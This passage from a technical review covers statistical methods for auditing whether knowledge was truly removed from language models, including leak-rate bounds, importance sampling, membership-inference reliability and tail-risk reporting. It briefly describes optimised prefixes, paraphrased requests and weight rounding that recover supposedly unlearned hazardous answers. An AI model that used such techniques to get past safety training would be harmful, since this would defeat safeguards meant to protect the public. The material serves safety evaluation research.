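| 64 | 4.6% | 95% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 62% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 17% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1.9% |

One wrong answer drawn at random is therefore very weak evidence that an item is gone. Even if an auditor sees no leak in 64 answers, a user who asks 64 times could still be very likely to see one. Leak@k does not solve this, because its estimate is zero for every k when none of the sampled answers leaks. A useful audit has to sample many more answers than a user is likely to request.

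If s of the n answers do leak, the exact upper bound, known as the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the value of p that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{s} \binom{n}{i}\,p^i(1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

One leak in 200 answers gives an upper bound of about 2.4%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided version, which splits the 5% chance of error between an upper and a lower bound. With no leaks in n answers, its upper bound is about 3.7/n.

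The calculation assumes that the test detects every leak. If it misses half of them, the bound doubles to about 6/n. The bound also applies only to the model, settings and wording the auditor used, and a claim about many items at once needs a stricter bound. Showing that one item's leak rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 answers without a leak. Doing this for all 1,273 questions in WMDP-Bio would take about 38 million.

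### Estimating leaks too rare to see

Researchers have developed several methods for studying outputs that ordinary sampling would almost never show. They tested the three described here on models that had learned to refuse harmful requests or that sometimes behaved badly. They did not test them on models from which a developer had removed knowledge, so the methods' accuracy in a removal audit is unknown.

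**Forecasting from the largest risks.** Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a company may test a model on a thousand queries and then deploy it to answer millions. For each test query they estimate the elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the query makes the model show the unwanted behaviour. They convert it to a score,

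$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

and keep the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that the top scores should lie close to a straight line:

$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b,$$

where ψ_n is the score that one query in n exceeds. They fit a and b to the ten scores and extend the line to larger values of n.

The risk can grow quickly with the number of queries. In an invented example, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least e⁻²⁰, or two in a billion, and one in 1,000 has at least e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. After 1,000 queries, the tester would have seen nothing alarming. But if the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of about e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, and the worst in 100,000 about 8%.

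Jones and colleagues used up to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, mostly for requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some misses were large enough to bring the average error to a factor of about 50. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

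Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. This takes only one pass through the model, but it leaves out all other wordings of the same content. In a smaller test that sampled answers, the method was correct in 75% of cases when it forecast whether any query would succeed more than half the time.

The forecast assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, which is false when people adapt their questions to the model's answers. A line fitted to the ten highest scores also depends heavily on which queries were in the test. In a removal audit, those ten scores might all come from thoroughly removed topics, and the line would then not reflect an intact topic that the test had missed.

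**Sampling from an altered copy.** Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling, an old method for estimating rare events. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the copy, and correct for the change:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

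Here P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that the original and the altered copy give to answer x, and h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the copy gives one once in five tries. In 500 samples from the copy, about 100 are harmful, and each counts for about 1/2,000. The estimate is therefore 100 × (1/2,000)/500, or one in 10,000. An auditor who took 500 samples from the original instead would see no harmful answer 95% of the time.

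In Angell and colleagues' tests, this method matched estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The auditor needs the model's weights to make the altered copy, and the copy must be able to produce everything the original can. If the copy almost never gives a kind of harmful answer that the original sometimes gives, most estimates will be too low, and the auditor won't be able to detect the error from the samples.

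For an unlearned model, the obvious copy to use would be the model from before unlearning, which readily gives the removed answers. Angell and colleagues did not try this, and it would work badly if the unlearned model now used very different words to express what it had kept.

They also counted how many of 313 harmful requests led to at least one harmful answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 1.6% with greedy decoding to 74.0% after 10,000 samples per request. Qwen2.5-7B also scored 1.6% with greedy decoding but reached only 63.9%. However, another language model judged the answers, and even rare errors add up over 10,000 samples. If the judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, it would flag 63% of the requests that never got a harmful answer. An auditor searching for rare leaks therefore needs either a test with a false-positive rate well below the leak rate or a manual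 check of the flagged answers.

Nazeri and colleagues calculate the lower limit on the probability of harm without estimation. A language model gives an exact probability to every possible answer, so they search for harmful answers and add up their probabilities. The true probability of harm can't be lower than this sum, however poor the search was. The guarantee requires only that every answer the test flags as harmful is in fact harmful.

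In the experiments, each method could generate about 1,000 tokens per setting, enough for roughly 10 to 100 answers. Ordinary sampling found nothing harmful and gave a lower limit of zero, with upper limits between 3.8% and 28.4%. The new method raised the lower limit in nearly every case, but never above about 1.3 in a million. An experiment covering several settings took about an hour on a high-end graphics processor.

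The method doesn't change the upper limit, so it can show that a model can produce an answer but not that the answer is gone. A lower limit above zero doesn't by itself show that the model has learned the answer, because without top-p or similar truncation, a language model gives almost any string of tokens some tiny probability, including facts it has never learned. In one case the method found a lower limit of about one in 100 trillion, which is weak evidence of knowledge unless a reference model gives the same answer a much smaller probability.

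### What a failed attempt leaves open

These methods mostly study how an unchanged model responds to a fixed question or a fixed source of questions. Rewording a question can bring back answers that the original wording does not. When Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 harmful requests in ordinary language, the probability of a harmful answer often shifted by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19%. A tester who sampled 10,000 answers to the first wording and found no leak would still not have known about the risk from the second. Scholten and colleagues also list their reliance on fixed inputs as a limitation.

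Changing the model can also bring answers back. Qian and colleagues recovered most of the seemingly forgotten answers from one unlearned model after only rounding its weights. Nobody can test every wording and every change, so the number of items an auditor recovers is a lower bound on the number that remain. A more skilful auditor or better methods may recover more.

A recovered answer counts towards that lower bound only if a reference model gives it less often under the same attempt and with the same number of samples.

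## How reliable is a verdict on a single item?

A tester who examines the worst cases instead of the average has little data. At a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.001%, 25,000 non-members allow only a quarter of one false positive. The threshold must therefore be above every non-member's score, so it depends on the highest one. Small random differences in training can change that score a lot. The strongest objection to judging a model by its worst cases is that measurements are noisiest in the tail, so a list of exposed examples may mostly reflect luck.

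### Do repeated runs flag the same examples?

Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, tested this with the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which compares models trained with and without each example. They ran the same experiment on CIFAR-10 twelve times, changing only the random seed. In each run they trained 256 classifiers and attacked each one, using the other 255 as shadow models. Each run's list contained the pictures that the attack correctly identified as members in at least one classifier at a false positive rate of 0.001%.

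Agreement is the number of pictures on all the lists being compared, divided by the number on at least one of them. It averaged 49.8% between two lists but was only 7.6% across all twelve, with 367 pictures on every list and 4,833 on at least one. Agreement fell to 2.5% when the training settings and the model's design also varied.

The drop from 50% to under 8% looks worse than it is, because a picture counts towards agreement only if it is on all twelve lists, and counts as a disagreement if it is on only some of them. If every exposed picture had the same two-in-three chance of making each list, agreement would be 50% between two lists and less than 1% across twelve. The actual figure for twelve lists is about ten times as high, so some pictures are exposed much more consistently than others.

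Rankings were steadier across runs than lists of the top-ranked items. Jebreel and colleagues ranked all 50,000 pictures by how much LiRA's score depended on whether a classifier had trained on them. The rankings from different runs had an average correlation of 0.835. Two runs shared 330 of their top 500 pictures on average, and all twelve runs shared 134. Pictures in one run's top 500 that missed the cut in another usually missed it narrowly, with 70% still in the top 1,500. An auditor can therefore rely more on a ranking to choose items for closer study than on a strict threshold to identify the worst cases.

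Hayes and colleagues found similar instability when they ran LiRA on language models. They trained 128 models, each on a random half of 16.8 million pieces of text, so about 64 models had trained on any given piece. For each piece, they calculated the probability that the attack would recognise it as a member in each of those 64 models. The mean was 0.543, barely better than a coin toss, and the typical standard deviation between models was 0.143. If the probabilities for an average piece follow a bell curve, they would fall below 0.5, favouring the wrong verdict, in about 38% of the models trained on it.

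The attack was more accurate on its highest-scoring examples. Against a model with 140 million weights, 713 of the top 1,000 were in the training data, compared with half of all candidates. Yet Hayes and colleagues could not get the model to reproduce any of the 713 with a meaningful probability. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of reproducing it. A correct verdict that a model trained on a text is therefore poor evidence that anyone could extract the text from it.

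### Do different tests agree about one model?

Jebreel and colleagues trained new models for every run, so different pictures may have been exposed each time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, ruled out that explanation by keeping the target model fixed. They ran seven attacks on it, six times each, and changed only the seed used to build the attack. At an FPR of 10%, two runs of the same attack shared on average less than 40% of the members they detected. The exception was a plain loss threshold, which always gives the same answer because it involves no randomness, but is useless for confident verdicts. At an FPR of 0.1%, most attacks consistently found fewer than ten of the 15,000 members.

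Because the model never changed, this disagreement is measurement error. Most of it came from how the tester divided the data among the shadow models, and the models' starting weights made little difference. Wang and colleagues ran LiRA with 20 shadow models, far fewer than the 256 Jebreel and colleagues used, which probably made its results less stable. But adding shadow models increased the overlap only slightly in their tests.

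Different attacks disagreed even more. When Wang and colleagues counted only the members that an attack found in all six runs, two attacks usually had less than 10% of them in common. They warn that researchers who check unlearning with one run of one attack may overestimate how well the unlearning worked, because another run or another attack might still identify a supposedly forgotten example.

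Some of this disagreement is useful, because different attacks detect different traces of training. Wang and colleagues combined four attacks, accepting a verdict from any attack whose six runs all agreed. On CIFAR-10, the combination found 5.0% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while the best single run found 1.0%. The combination took about 58 hours on a graphics processor for a small image classifier.

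### How many flags are right?

Even if a test is perfectly repeatable, most of the items it flags can still be false positives when intact items are rare. Suppose 5 of 1,000 items are intact and the test has a true-positive rate (TPR) of 90%. It will flag 4.5 of the intact items on average, and its false-positive rate (FPR) determines how many of the other 995 it also flags.

| FPR | Intact items flagged | Absent items flagged | Share of flags that are right |
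|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 | 99.5 | 4% |
| 1% | 4.5 | 10 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 4.5 | 1 | 82% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, you can't tell from the number of flags whether anything survived. A model with nothing intact would produce about 10 flags, give or take 3, and the model with five intact items would produce about 14.

The auditor can retest the flagged items. If the second test has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently of the first, 98% of the items that fail both tests will be intact. Wang and colleagues got some of this benefit by repeating their attacks. For three of the attacks, more than 95% of the examples flagged in every run were members, but half of the candidates were members to begin with. At the same error rates, a precision of 95% would fall to about 9% if only one candidate in 200 were a member. Repetition also doesn't correct mistakes that have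 a common cause, such as a question whose answer is easy to guess.

Jebreel and colleagues measured how much base rates matter for models closer to those that companies deploy. They compared their original CIFAR-10 classifiers with two improved versions. One used stronger regularisation (training methods that discourage memorising, such as randomly altering the pictures), and the other combined regularisation with a model already trained on ImageNet. They also set LiRA's threshold from the shadow models alone, as an outside attacker would have to, and aimed for an FPR of 0.001%.

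| Classifier | Accuracy on new pictures | TPR | Precision if 10% are members | Precision if 1% are members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.6% | 4.0% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| Regularised | 94.1% | 0.2% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| Regularised and pretrained | 97.0% | 0.1% | 70.8% | 49.1% |

The better classifiers leaked less information, and the attack's remaining verdicts on them were less trustworthy. One reason is that thresholds calibrated on the shadow models were often wrong for the target. For the regularised classifiers, the actual FPR averaged 0.033%, more than thirty times the intended rate, and it varied enormously between classifiers. Precision varied just as widely. At a base rate of 1%, its standard deviation was 35 percentage points for the regularised classifiers and 45 for the pretrained ones. Jebreel and colleagues ran this experiment on small image classifiers, not on language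 models.

A clean verdict, by contrast, is more reliable when intact items are rare. With an FPR of 1%, the test in the first table leaves about 985 items unflagged, including an average of only 0.5 intact items, so a clean verdict is wrong about one time in 2,000. But the auditor's confidence comes largely from the assumption that only one item in 200 was intact before the test, and it also depends on the TPR of 90%. If the real TPR is 20%, the auditor will clear four of the five intact items on average.

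### Where the false positives gather

The calculation so far assumes that every absent item has the same chance of a false flag. In real tests that chance varies, and because the overall FPR is an average, a low value can hide a group of items with a high FPR.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, looked for such groups. They imagined a court case in which an investigator uses a membership test to show that a company trained a model on private pictures. The company would then produce similar pictures that it certainly did not use and ask the court to run the same test on them. To find these look-alikes, Rezaei and Liu took the pictures that the test flagged most confidently and searched another public collection for pictures of the same class that the model represented internally in nearly the same way.

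For one CIFAR-10 classifier, LiRA's lowest achievable FPR was 0.011% on ordinary non-members and roughly 1.1% on the look-alikes, about a hundred times higher. On another classifier, the FPR of an attack that adjusts for each picture's difficulty in a simpler way rose from 0.003% to about 5%. The increase was sometimes much smaller, as on photographs of house numbers, where LiRA's FPR only tripled, from 1.3% to 4%. The CIFAR-10 classifier that LiRA attacked was also badly overfitted, with 98% accuracy on its training pictures and 75% on new ones, so the problem may be milder in better models.

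Rezaei and Liu conclude that the attacks detect a kind of picture that the model has memorised, but cannot reliably identify which picture of that kind was in the training data. They compare this to a problem in forensic science. In one design for testing firearm examiners, the gun that fired the bullet was always among the candidates, and the false-positive rate was 0.02%. In a similar study where that gun could be missing, the rate was 1.5%.

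A removal audit could go wrong in the same way if a model has lost a particular fact but still knows the surrounding subject well. Suppose an auditor has 10,000 control items that the model never learned, and 100 of them are on a subject close to one it knows. The test wrongly flags 10 of those 100 and none of the rest. The overall FPR is 0.1%, the rate at which 82% of flags were correct in the earlier example. Within that subject, however, the FPR is 10%, and only about 4% of flags would be correct at the same base rate.

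Reporting the false positive rate (FPR) for each subject separately would reveal this, as long as each subject has enough controls. If the test flags none of 100 controls in a subject, the FPR there could still be as high as 3%.

### Controls that the model never learned

These rates depend on having items that are certainly absent from the model. Researchers found that such items are hard to obtain for language models trained on web text, and many published results depended on bad ones.

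The usual method was to collect text that the model had probably trained on and compare it with newer text that it could not have seen. WikiMIA, a widely used test set, takes its members from Wikipedia pages on events before 2017 and its non-members from pages on events from 2023 onwards. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed that the two groups can be told apart without access to a model. At a false positive rate of 5%, a rule that only looked for dates identified 52.3% of members, and a simple classifier based on which words occur identified 94.7%. The best published attack, which had access to a model, identified 43.2%.

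Das and colleagues found the same flaw in eight test sets, including some designed to avoid it. One set compared scientific papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023, yet the March papers were about 25 times more likely to contain either the term "GPT-4" or a phrase from a conference template. LAION-MI, a set of captioned images, is especially relevant to audits of the tail because its makers selected members and non-members that were hard to tell apart on average, but the unusual ones were still easy to separate. A blind rule found 8.9% of members at an FPR of 1%, compared with 2.5% for the best real attack.

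Strong results on such sets don't show that an attack detects anything about the model, since it may only be detecting old text. The same mistake is possible in a removal audit whenever the control items differ from the audited ones. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option answers 46% of WMDP-Bio's questions correctly. An auditor who wrote control questions with options of equal length might measure a false-positive rate of 25%, and would then mistake the other 21 points for surviving knowledge. If the controls were easier to guess than the real questions, the auditor would instead miss items that were still intact.

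The auditor can check whether the audited items and the controls are comparable by training a classifier to separate them using only the wording of the questions. If it succeeds, the two groups are not comparable. Even if it fails on average, a few unusual items may still differ, as they did in LAION-MI.

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds cleaner controls from the order in which a model reads its training data. It uses a copy of the model saved partway through training, and counts text the model had read by then as members and text it read later as non-members. Both come from the same distribution. The method works only for models whose developers publish the training data and the intermediate copies, such as the Pythia and OLMo families. It also guarantees only that the saved copy had not read a particular text. That copy may have learned the same fact from another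 text, so the method is better suited to claims about training examples than to claims about knowledge.

Asking a reference model the same questions avoids any difference between audited items and controls, but it introduces differences between the two models. Jebreel and colleagues' thresholds show that even models trained in the same way can need different thresholds. Hayes and colleagues describe the problem of setting a false positive rate in practice as unresolved, mainly because it requires cooperation or data from both model developers and data owners.

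### Clearing many items at once

Sampling a model's responses directly avoids some of these problems, because the auditor can see whether the answer appears in them. Clearing many items together is harder. For a single item, ruling out a leak rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 clean responses.

The 5% risk of error applies to each item separately. Suppose all 1,273 questions in WMDP-Bio leaked exactly 1% of the time and the auditor drew 300 answers to each. About 62 of them would show no leak, and the auditor would wrongly clear them. To keep the risk of even one such mistake below 5%, the auditor can divide the 5% equally among the items. For m items and a leak rate of p, the number of clean answers needed for each is

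$$n \ge \frac{\ln(m/0.05)}{-\ln(1-p)}.$$

| Items cleared together | Clean answers needed for each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 299 |
| 50 | 688 | 34,400 |
| 1,273 | 1,010 | about 1.3 million |

The number of answers needed for each item grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of m. The guarantee also holds when leaks are related, for example because several items come from one textbook. The total is practical for a small model: at the speed Reisizadeh and colleagues reported, 1.3 million answers would take under three hours to generate and about eight hours to score. Ruling out a leak rate of one in 10,000 for all 1,273 questions would take about 129 million answers, a hundred times as many.

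A rule that accepts no leaks can fail an item that is well below the 1% limit. For example, an item that leaks on average once in 2,000 answers has a 40% chance of leaking at least once in 1,010. The auditor could instead plan for about 1,270 answers and allow one leak. The auditor has to choose the rule before the test, because sampling until the result looks acceptable invalidates the stated confidence. Some absent items will fail any such rule because they are easy to guess, and for those the auditor has to compare the leak rate with a reference model's.

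Avoiding false flags across a long list is harder. To have less than a 5% chance of wrongly flagging any of 1,000 absent items, a test needs a false positive rate of about 0.005%. Demonstrating a rate that low would take about 60,000 control items with no false flags. Few auditors will have that many, so it makes more sense to treat a flag as a reason for further testing.

### One released model or a training method

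Even when the tail is noisy, the average is not a safe substitute for it. If twelve training runs expose twelve partly different sets of people, each model still exposes somebody. Jebreel and colleagues likewise say their results limit what a tester can conclude about individual examples from one run, but do not mean that a fixed, deployed model is free of risk.

How much the instability matters depends on the claim. *Lost in the Averages* (2024) separates the risk to a record averaged over many possible training sets from the risk in one particular training set. Its results suggest that the first is the mean of the second, so a record with a low average risk may be badly exposed in the data that a developer actually used. Even for one training set, the risk is a probability only because the starting weights vary. Once a developer has released a model, its weights are fixed too, and whether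 other training runs would have exposed the same item is irrelevant.

This reply answers only part of the objection, because Wang and colleagues' attacks gave conflicting results on a model that never changed. But a tester can reduce that kind of error by repeating the attack, combining several attacks and retesting whatever they flag. Direct sampling is less prone to it. With fixed settings and wording, a released model has a definite probability of giving a removed answer, and the auditor can estimate that probability as closely as the budget allows. LiRA has to infer membership from small shifts in confidence, which are much less reliable evidence than a full procedure or a specific number that a reference model almost never produces.

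Auditors can also use less compute if they only need to learn whether a model is exposed at all. In *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025) predict LiRA's success from the model's losses on its training data and on new data. Across ten designs of image classifier, their predictions of the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% had a typical error of 3.6 percentage points. This is accurate enough to pick out a very leaky model but too coarse for a well-regularised one, where the TPR may be below 1%. The method also can't identify which examples are at risk.

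To show that an unlearning method reliably removes a certain fact, a developer has to repeat the training as well as the test, since a fact that disappeared in one run may survive in the next. Jebreel and colleagues' twelve runs suggest that it is easier to predict roughly how many items will survive than which ones.

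## What should a removal audit report?

In a hypothetical audit, a developer says its model has unlearned a subject. The auditor tests 400 items, all harmless stand-ins for dangerous facts. Experts have marked 40 of them as severe, meaning that the fact each one stands for could do serious harm by itself. Unknown to the auditor, six items are intact. With one four-choice question per item, the model's expected accuracy is about 26.1%, compared with 25% for chance. The standard error at chance level is 2.2 points, so the auditor would ordinarily conclude that the model is guessing.

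This auditor instead asks about each item in eight forms, each with new wording, new wrong options and a new position for the right answer. An item's score is the number of forms the model gets right. The extra questions also make the average more precise, but not enough to reliably detect the six intact items. Over 3,200 answers, the standard error falls to 0.8 points at best, so accuracy must rise by about 1.3 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. The six intact items raise expected accuracy by only 1.1 points.

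Item scores are more revealing, because a model will rarely get eight answers about one item right by luck. A model that guessed independently each time would get all eight right about once in 4⁸, or 65,536, tries.

### Where to set the threshold

Real guesses are not independent. If the right option sounds more technical than the others, a model may pick it in every form. Suppose 20 of the 400 items have a clue like this, and a model that never learned them is right 80% of the time. It will get all eight forms right on about three of those items (20 × 0.8⁸), whereas independent guessing predicts 0.006 items in the whole set.

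The auditor therefore has to measure how high absent items score, preferably with two kinds of control, because each has a different weakness. A reference model can answer the same questions, but it may guess differently from the audited model. The audited model can also answer questions about invented facts, which no model has learned, but these differ from the questions in the audit. Their answers have to be hard to guess, unlike the answers to many of Easley and Farquhar's questions about invented authors. Arbitrary details, such as the melting point of a fictional compound, are safer.

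Suppose the results are as follows.

| Forms right, out of eight | Audited model | Reference model | Audited model, 400 invented facts | Independent guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 269 | 273 | 274 | 271 |
| 3–4 | 109 | 111 | 112 | 118 |
| 5–6 | 14 | 14 | 13 | 11 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.006 |

Three of the 800 control results reach seven, so a threshold of seven has a false-positive rate of about 0.4%. The auditor should use the control results to set the threshold before looking at the audited items.

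### What each figure adds

The audited model's accuracy over all forms is 26.3%, and the reference model's is 25.1%. The two models' distributions of item scores look alike up to a score of six and differ only above that, so the difference in accuracy comes from the highest-scoring items. A model with slight knowledge of everything could have the same average, but its whole distribution would be shifted upwards.

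The audited model reaches the threshold on eight items. The reference model also reaches it on two of them, so those two are probably easy to guess. But the reference model may have learned them from a document its filter missed, so the auditor should examine them further instead of clearing them. Only the audited model reaches the threshold on the other six. If each model were equally likely to be ahead on each item, the audited model would be ahead on all six 1 time in 64.

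An audit should also report an interval for the count if the 400 items are a random sample from a larger subject. Six out of 400 is 1.5%, with a 95% interval from 0.6% to 3.2%. In a subject with 10,000 such facts, that interval is about 55 to 325 intact facts.

Reporting results by severity can reveal that severe items survived more often than the others. Suppose four of the six surviving items are severe. The survival rate is then 10% for severe items (interval 3% to 24%) and 0.6% for the others (0.1% to 2%). Average accuracy on the severe items would still be a poor guide to how many survived, because its expected value is 32.5% and its standard error is 6.8 points.

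An auditor could instead combine the two groups by giving severe items more weight. The weighted share of intact items is 5.5% if a severe item counts ten times as much as an ordinary one, and 9.9% if it counts a thousand times as much. The weight is a matter of judgement, so the separate counts are more useful to a reader who would choose a different weight. Forty severe items is also a small sample. Even if the auditor had flagged none of them, up to 7% of the severe facts in the wider subject could be intact.

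An audit should report the worst item separately, but six items tie at eight out of eight. To distinguish them, the auditor can sample perhaps 1,000 written answers for each and report the highest rate at which the model states the fact, with a bound adjusted for the number of items tested.

Written answers also guard against a flaw in multiple-choice tests. Feng and colleagues found that an optimised prefix gave an unlearned model 53.9% accuracy on biosecurity questions when they scored the letter it favoured, but only 26.3% when they scored what it wrote. They recommend publishing a "cross-format leakage matrix", which lists the results for each answer format separately. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) similarly argues that the standard benchmarks give little evidence of whether the same information is accessible by some other route.

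### The mean of the worst 5%

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure borrowed from finance, lies between the average and the single worst item. At the 95% level it is

$$\text{CVaR}_{0.95} = \mathbb{E}\big[S \mid S \ge \text{VaR}_{0.95}\big],$$

where S is the score of a randomly chosen item and VaR₀.₉₅ is the score that marks off the top 5%. Ties are common when scores are whole numbers, so it is simpler to average exactly the k highest scores:

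$$\text{CVaR}_{0.95} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_{(i)}, \qquad k = 0.05\,n.$$

Here s₍₁₎ is the highest score, s₍₂₎ the next highest, and so on. With 400 items, k is 20. The audited model's 20 highest scores are six 8s, two 7s, three 6s and nine 5s. Their mean is 6.25 out of 8, or 78%.

Much of that figure comes from selection. The auditor chose these items because they scored highest, and some scored high by luck. A model that guessed independently on every item would still have a CVaR of about 58%, and the reference model's is 65%.

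The auditor can remove the luck by keeping the 20 selected items, writing eight new forms for each and counting only the new answers. Suppose the six intact items get 47 of 48 forms right, the two guessable ones get 13 of 16, and the other twelve fall back to chance. The audited model's figure drops from 78% to 52.5%. The reference model's own worst 20 drop from 65% to about 31%, because only the two guessable items keep their high scores. The gap between the models grows from 13 points to about 22.

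CVaR is still an average, so it can't replace the result for the worst item. With fresh questions, a single intact item among 20 absent ones would raise CVaR by less than four points.

Selection also distorts comparisons between models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's earlier models did worse on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, and notes that this is expected because attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. Similarly, an auditor who finds 20 weak items in one model and then tests a second model only on those 20 would make the second model look better than it is.

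### Checking that the audit can find anything

An audit that flags nothing may be missing knowledge the model still has. To check, a developer can plant harmless invented facts in the training data, as privacy researchers do with canaries, and leave them there when removing the real subject. The audit should then flag the invented facts.

Planted facts that nobody tried to remove are easier to detect than facts that unlearning has partly erased. Suppose the developer plants 40 facts, leaves 20 alone and puts the other 20 through a deliberately short round of unlearning. If the audit flags 19 of the untouched facts and 11 of the damaged ones, its true-positive rate is about 95% for the first group and 55% for the second (95% interval: 32% to 77%). Six flags on the real items could then mean that anywhere from 6 to about 11 of those items remain in the model.

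The planted facts should also vary in how often they appear in the training data, because Krishnan and colleagues found that frequent facts were harder to unlearn. If the model has already finished training, the auditor can fine-tune a copy on the invented facts, though the copy may store them differently from facts learned in pretraining.

*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) argues that the usual tests give users no verifiable evidence of deletion. It proposes checking whether a comparison of the model before and after unlearning can separate the forget set from the retain set. None of the eleven methods it tested did well on both this measure and the three usual ones. Its own method trains a clear difference between the two sets into the model and hides it from outside users. This could help prove that a developer processed the right examples, but it is weak evidence that the knowledge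 is gone, because the developer trained the difference in on purpose.

### Writing questions that cover the subject

All these figures describe only the items in the test. Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Clarity*, measured how much a well-known test leaves out. MUSE is a benchmark in which models have to forget a set of news articles or books, and it checks their knowledge with just 100 questions. Jiang and colleagues built a much larger set in three steps:

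1. A language model trained to extract facts turned the texts into a knowledge graph, a network in which each link is one fact, such as "Harry Potter – attends – Hogwarts School".
2. They deleted every fact that also appeared in the texts the model was supposed to remember.
3. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote about four questions for each remaining fact, using the fact and the passage it came from.

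This gave 69,609 questions about the news articles and 111,855 about the books. They estimated that MUSE's own questions covered 0.78% of the facts in the articles and 7.11% of those in the books.

The larger set changed the verdict on some methods. After unlearning with one version of NPO, the model gave no exact right answers to MUSE's questions about the books, down from 25 before. On the larger set, it gave 1,435, down from 4,729. For a version of gradient ascent on the news articles, exact answers fell by 45% on MUSE's questions but by only 21% on the larger set. Jiang and colleagues present the larger counts as a more than hundredfold gain in detection, but they asked nearly 700 times as many questions about the news articles, so the proportional falls are a fairer comparison. They also had no comparison model that had never seen the texts, so they couldn't rule out that some of the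 1,435 answers were guesses.

On the news articles, removing the overlap with the retained texts cut the number of questions by 45% and the number of apparent failures, judged by exact answers, by more than 71%. Without that step, an auditor would count knowledge the model was meant to keep as a failure of the removal method.

Writing test items automatically introduces errors. When the researchers checked samples by hand, 76% of the facts extracted from the news articles were accurate, as were 61% of those from the books. The answers matched the source 91% of the time for the news articles and 84% for the books. If the reference answer is wrong, a model that gives the correct one will seem to have lost the fact, so people need to check at least the severe items.

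A graph built from the forget set can't reveal a dangerous topic that the forget set lacks. For hazardous subjects, the auditor should start from a threat model and list the steps an attacker would need before writing any questions. The report can then state how many of those steps have at least one question.

### Tail measures in other safety tests

Researchers in neighbouring fields already report this kind of figure. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, tested eleven language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts, had three models (two of them among the eleven) score the harm in each answer, and used CVaR as their main measure. They say that average scores conceal large differences in the tail, but their own table only modestly supports this. Average harm and CVaR rank the eleven models in the same order except for one pair of neighbours, so the average would have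 led to much the same choice of model in that experiment. Average harm is nearly 14 times as high for the worst model as for the best, while CVaR is about five times as high. Because tail estimates are uncertain, they sort models into tiers instead of ranking those whose intervals overlap.

A count of items above a threshold can also guide training. Fine-tuning a model for a new task can weaken its refusals, and developers usually limit the average damage. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves that such a limit still allows many severe failures. For example, if the average damage must stay below 0.1, almost 10% of the examples can still exceed a damage of 1. The paper instead limits the share of examples whose damage, relative to the original model, exceeds a set level. A removal audit could state its standard in the same form, such as "the model's score may exceed the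 reference model's by more than a set margin on at most 1% of items, and on no severe item".

OpenAI's card also contains a worst-case measure. In its tests with attackers who adapt over several turns, a model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts.

### What developers and public bodies report

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the most detailed standard for reporting dangerous capabilities, asks for less than the worked audit provides. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote it for chemical and biological tests after consulting 23 experts. It asks for the number of items, an example question, a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs, and a summary such as the mean or the maximum score. It calls a plot of the full distribution "encouraged, but not necessary". It does recognise the argument for tails, saying that maximum scores may deserve extra weight when one dangerous answer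 could have serious consequences.

Developers did not meet even this standard in 2025. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared it with the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before the standard did. None of the companies gave an example question or said what result would overturn its conclusions. Only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for a virology test that all three had used. Anthropic included a private test of 33 questions on bioweapons, but readers could not tell whether it tested factual recall or planning.

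The GPT-6 Astra card, from September 2026, gives more detail but still treats each biology test as one score to compare with a threshold. On 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, the model scored 63.33% against a threshold of 80%. Sampling error alone could move that score by about 12 points either way. The card's text gives 95% intervals for the fixed jailbreak tests but not for this score. Removal audits should copy the card's adjustment of counting refusals and evasive answers as correct, since a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. This adjustment raises the score to 90%.

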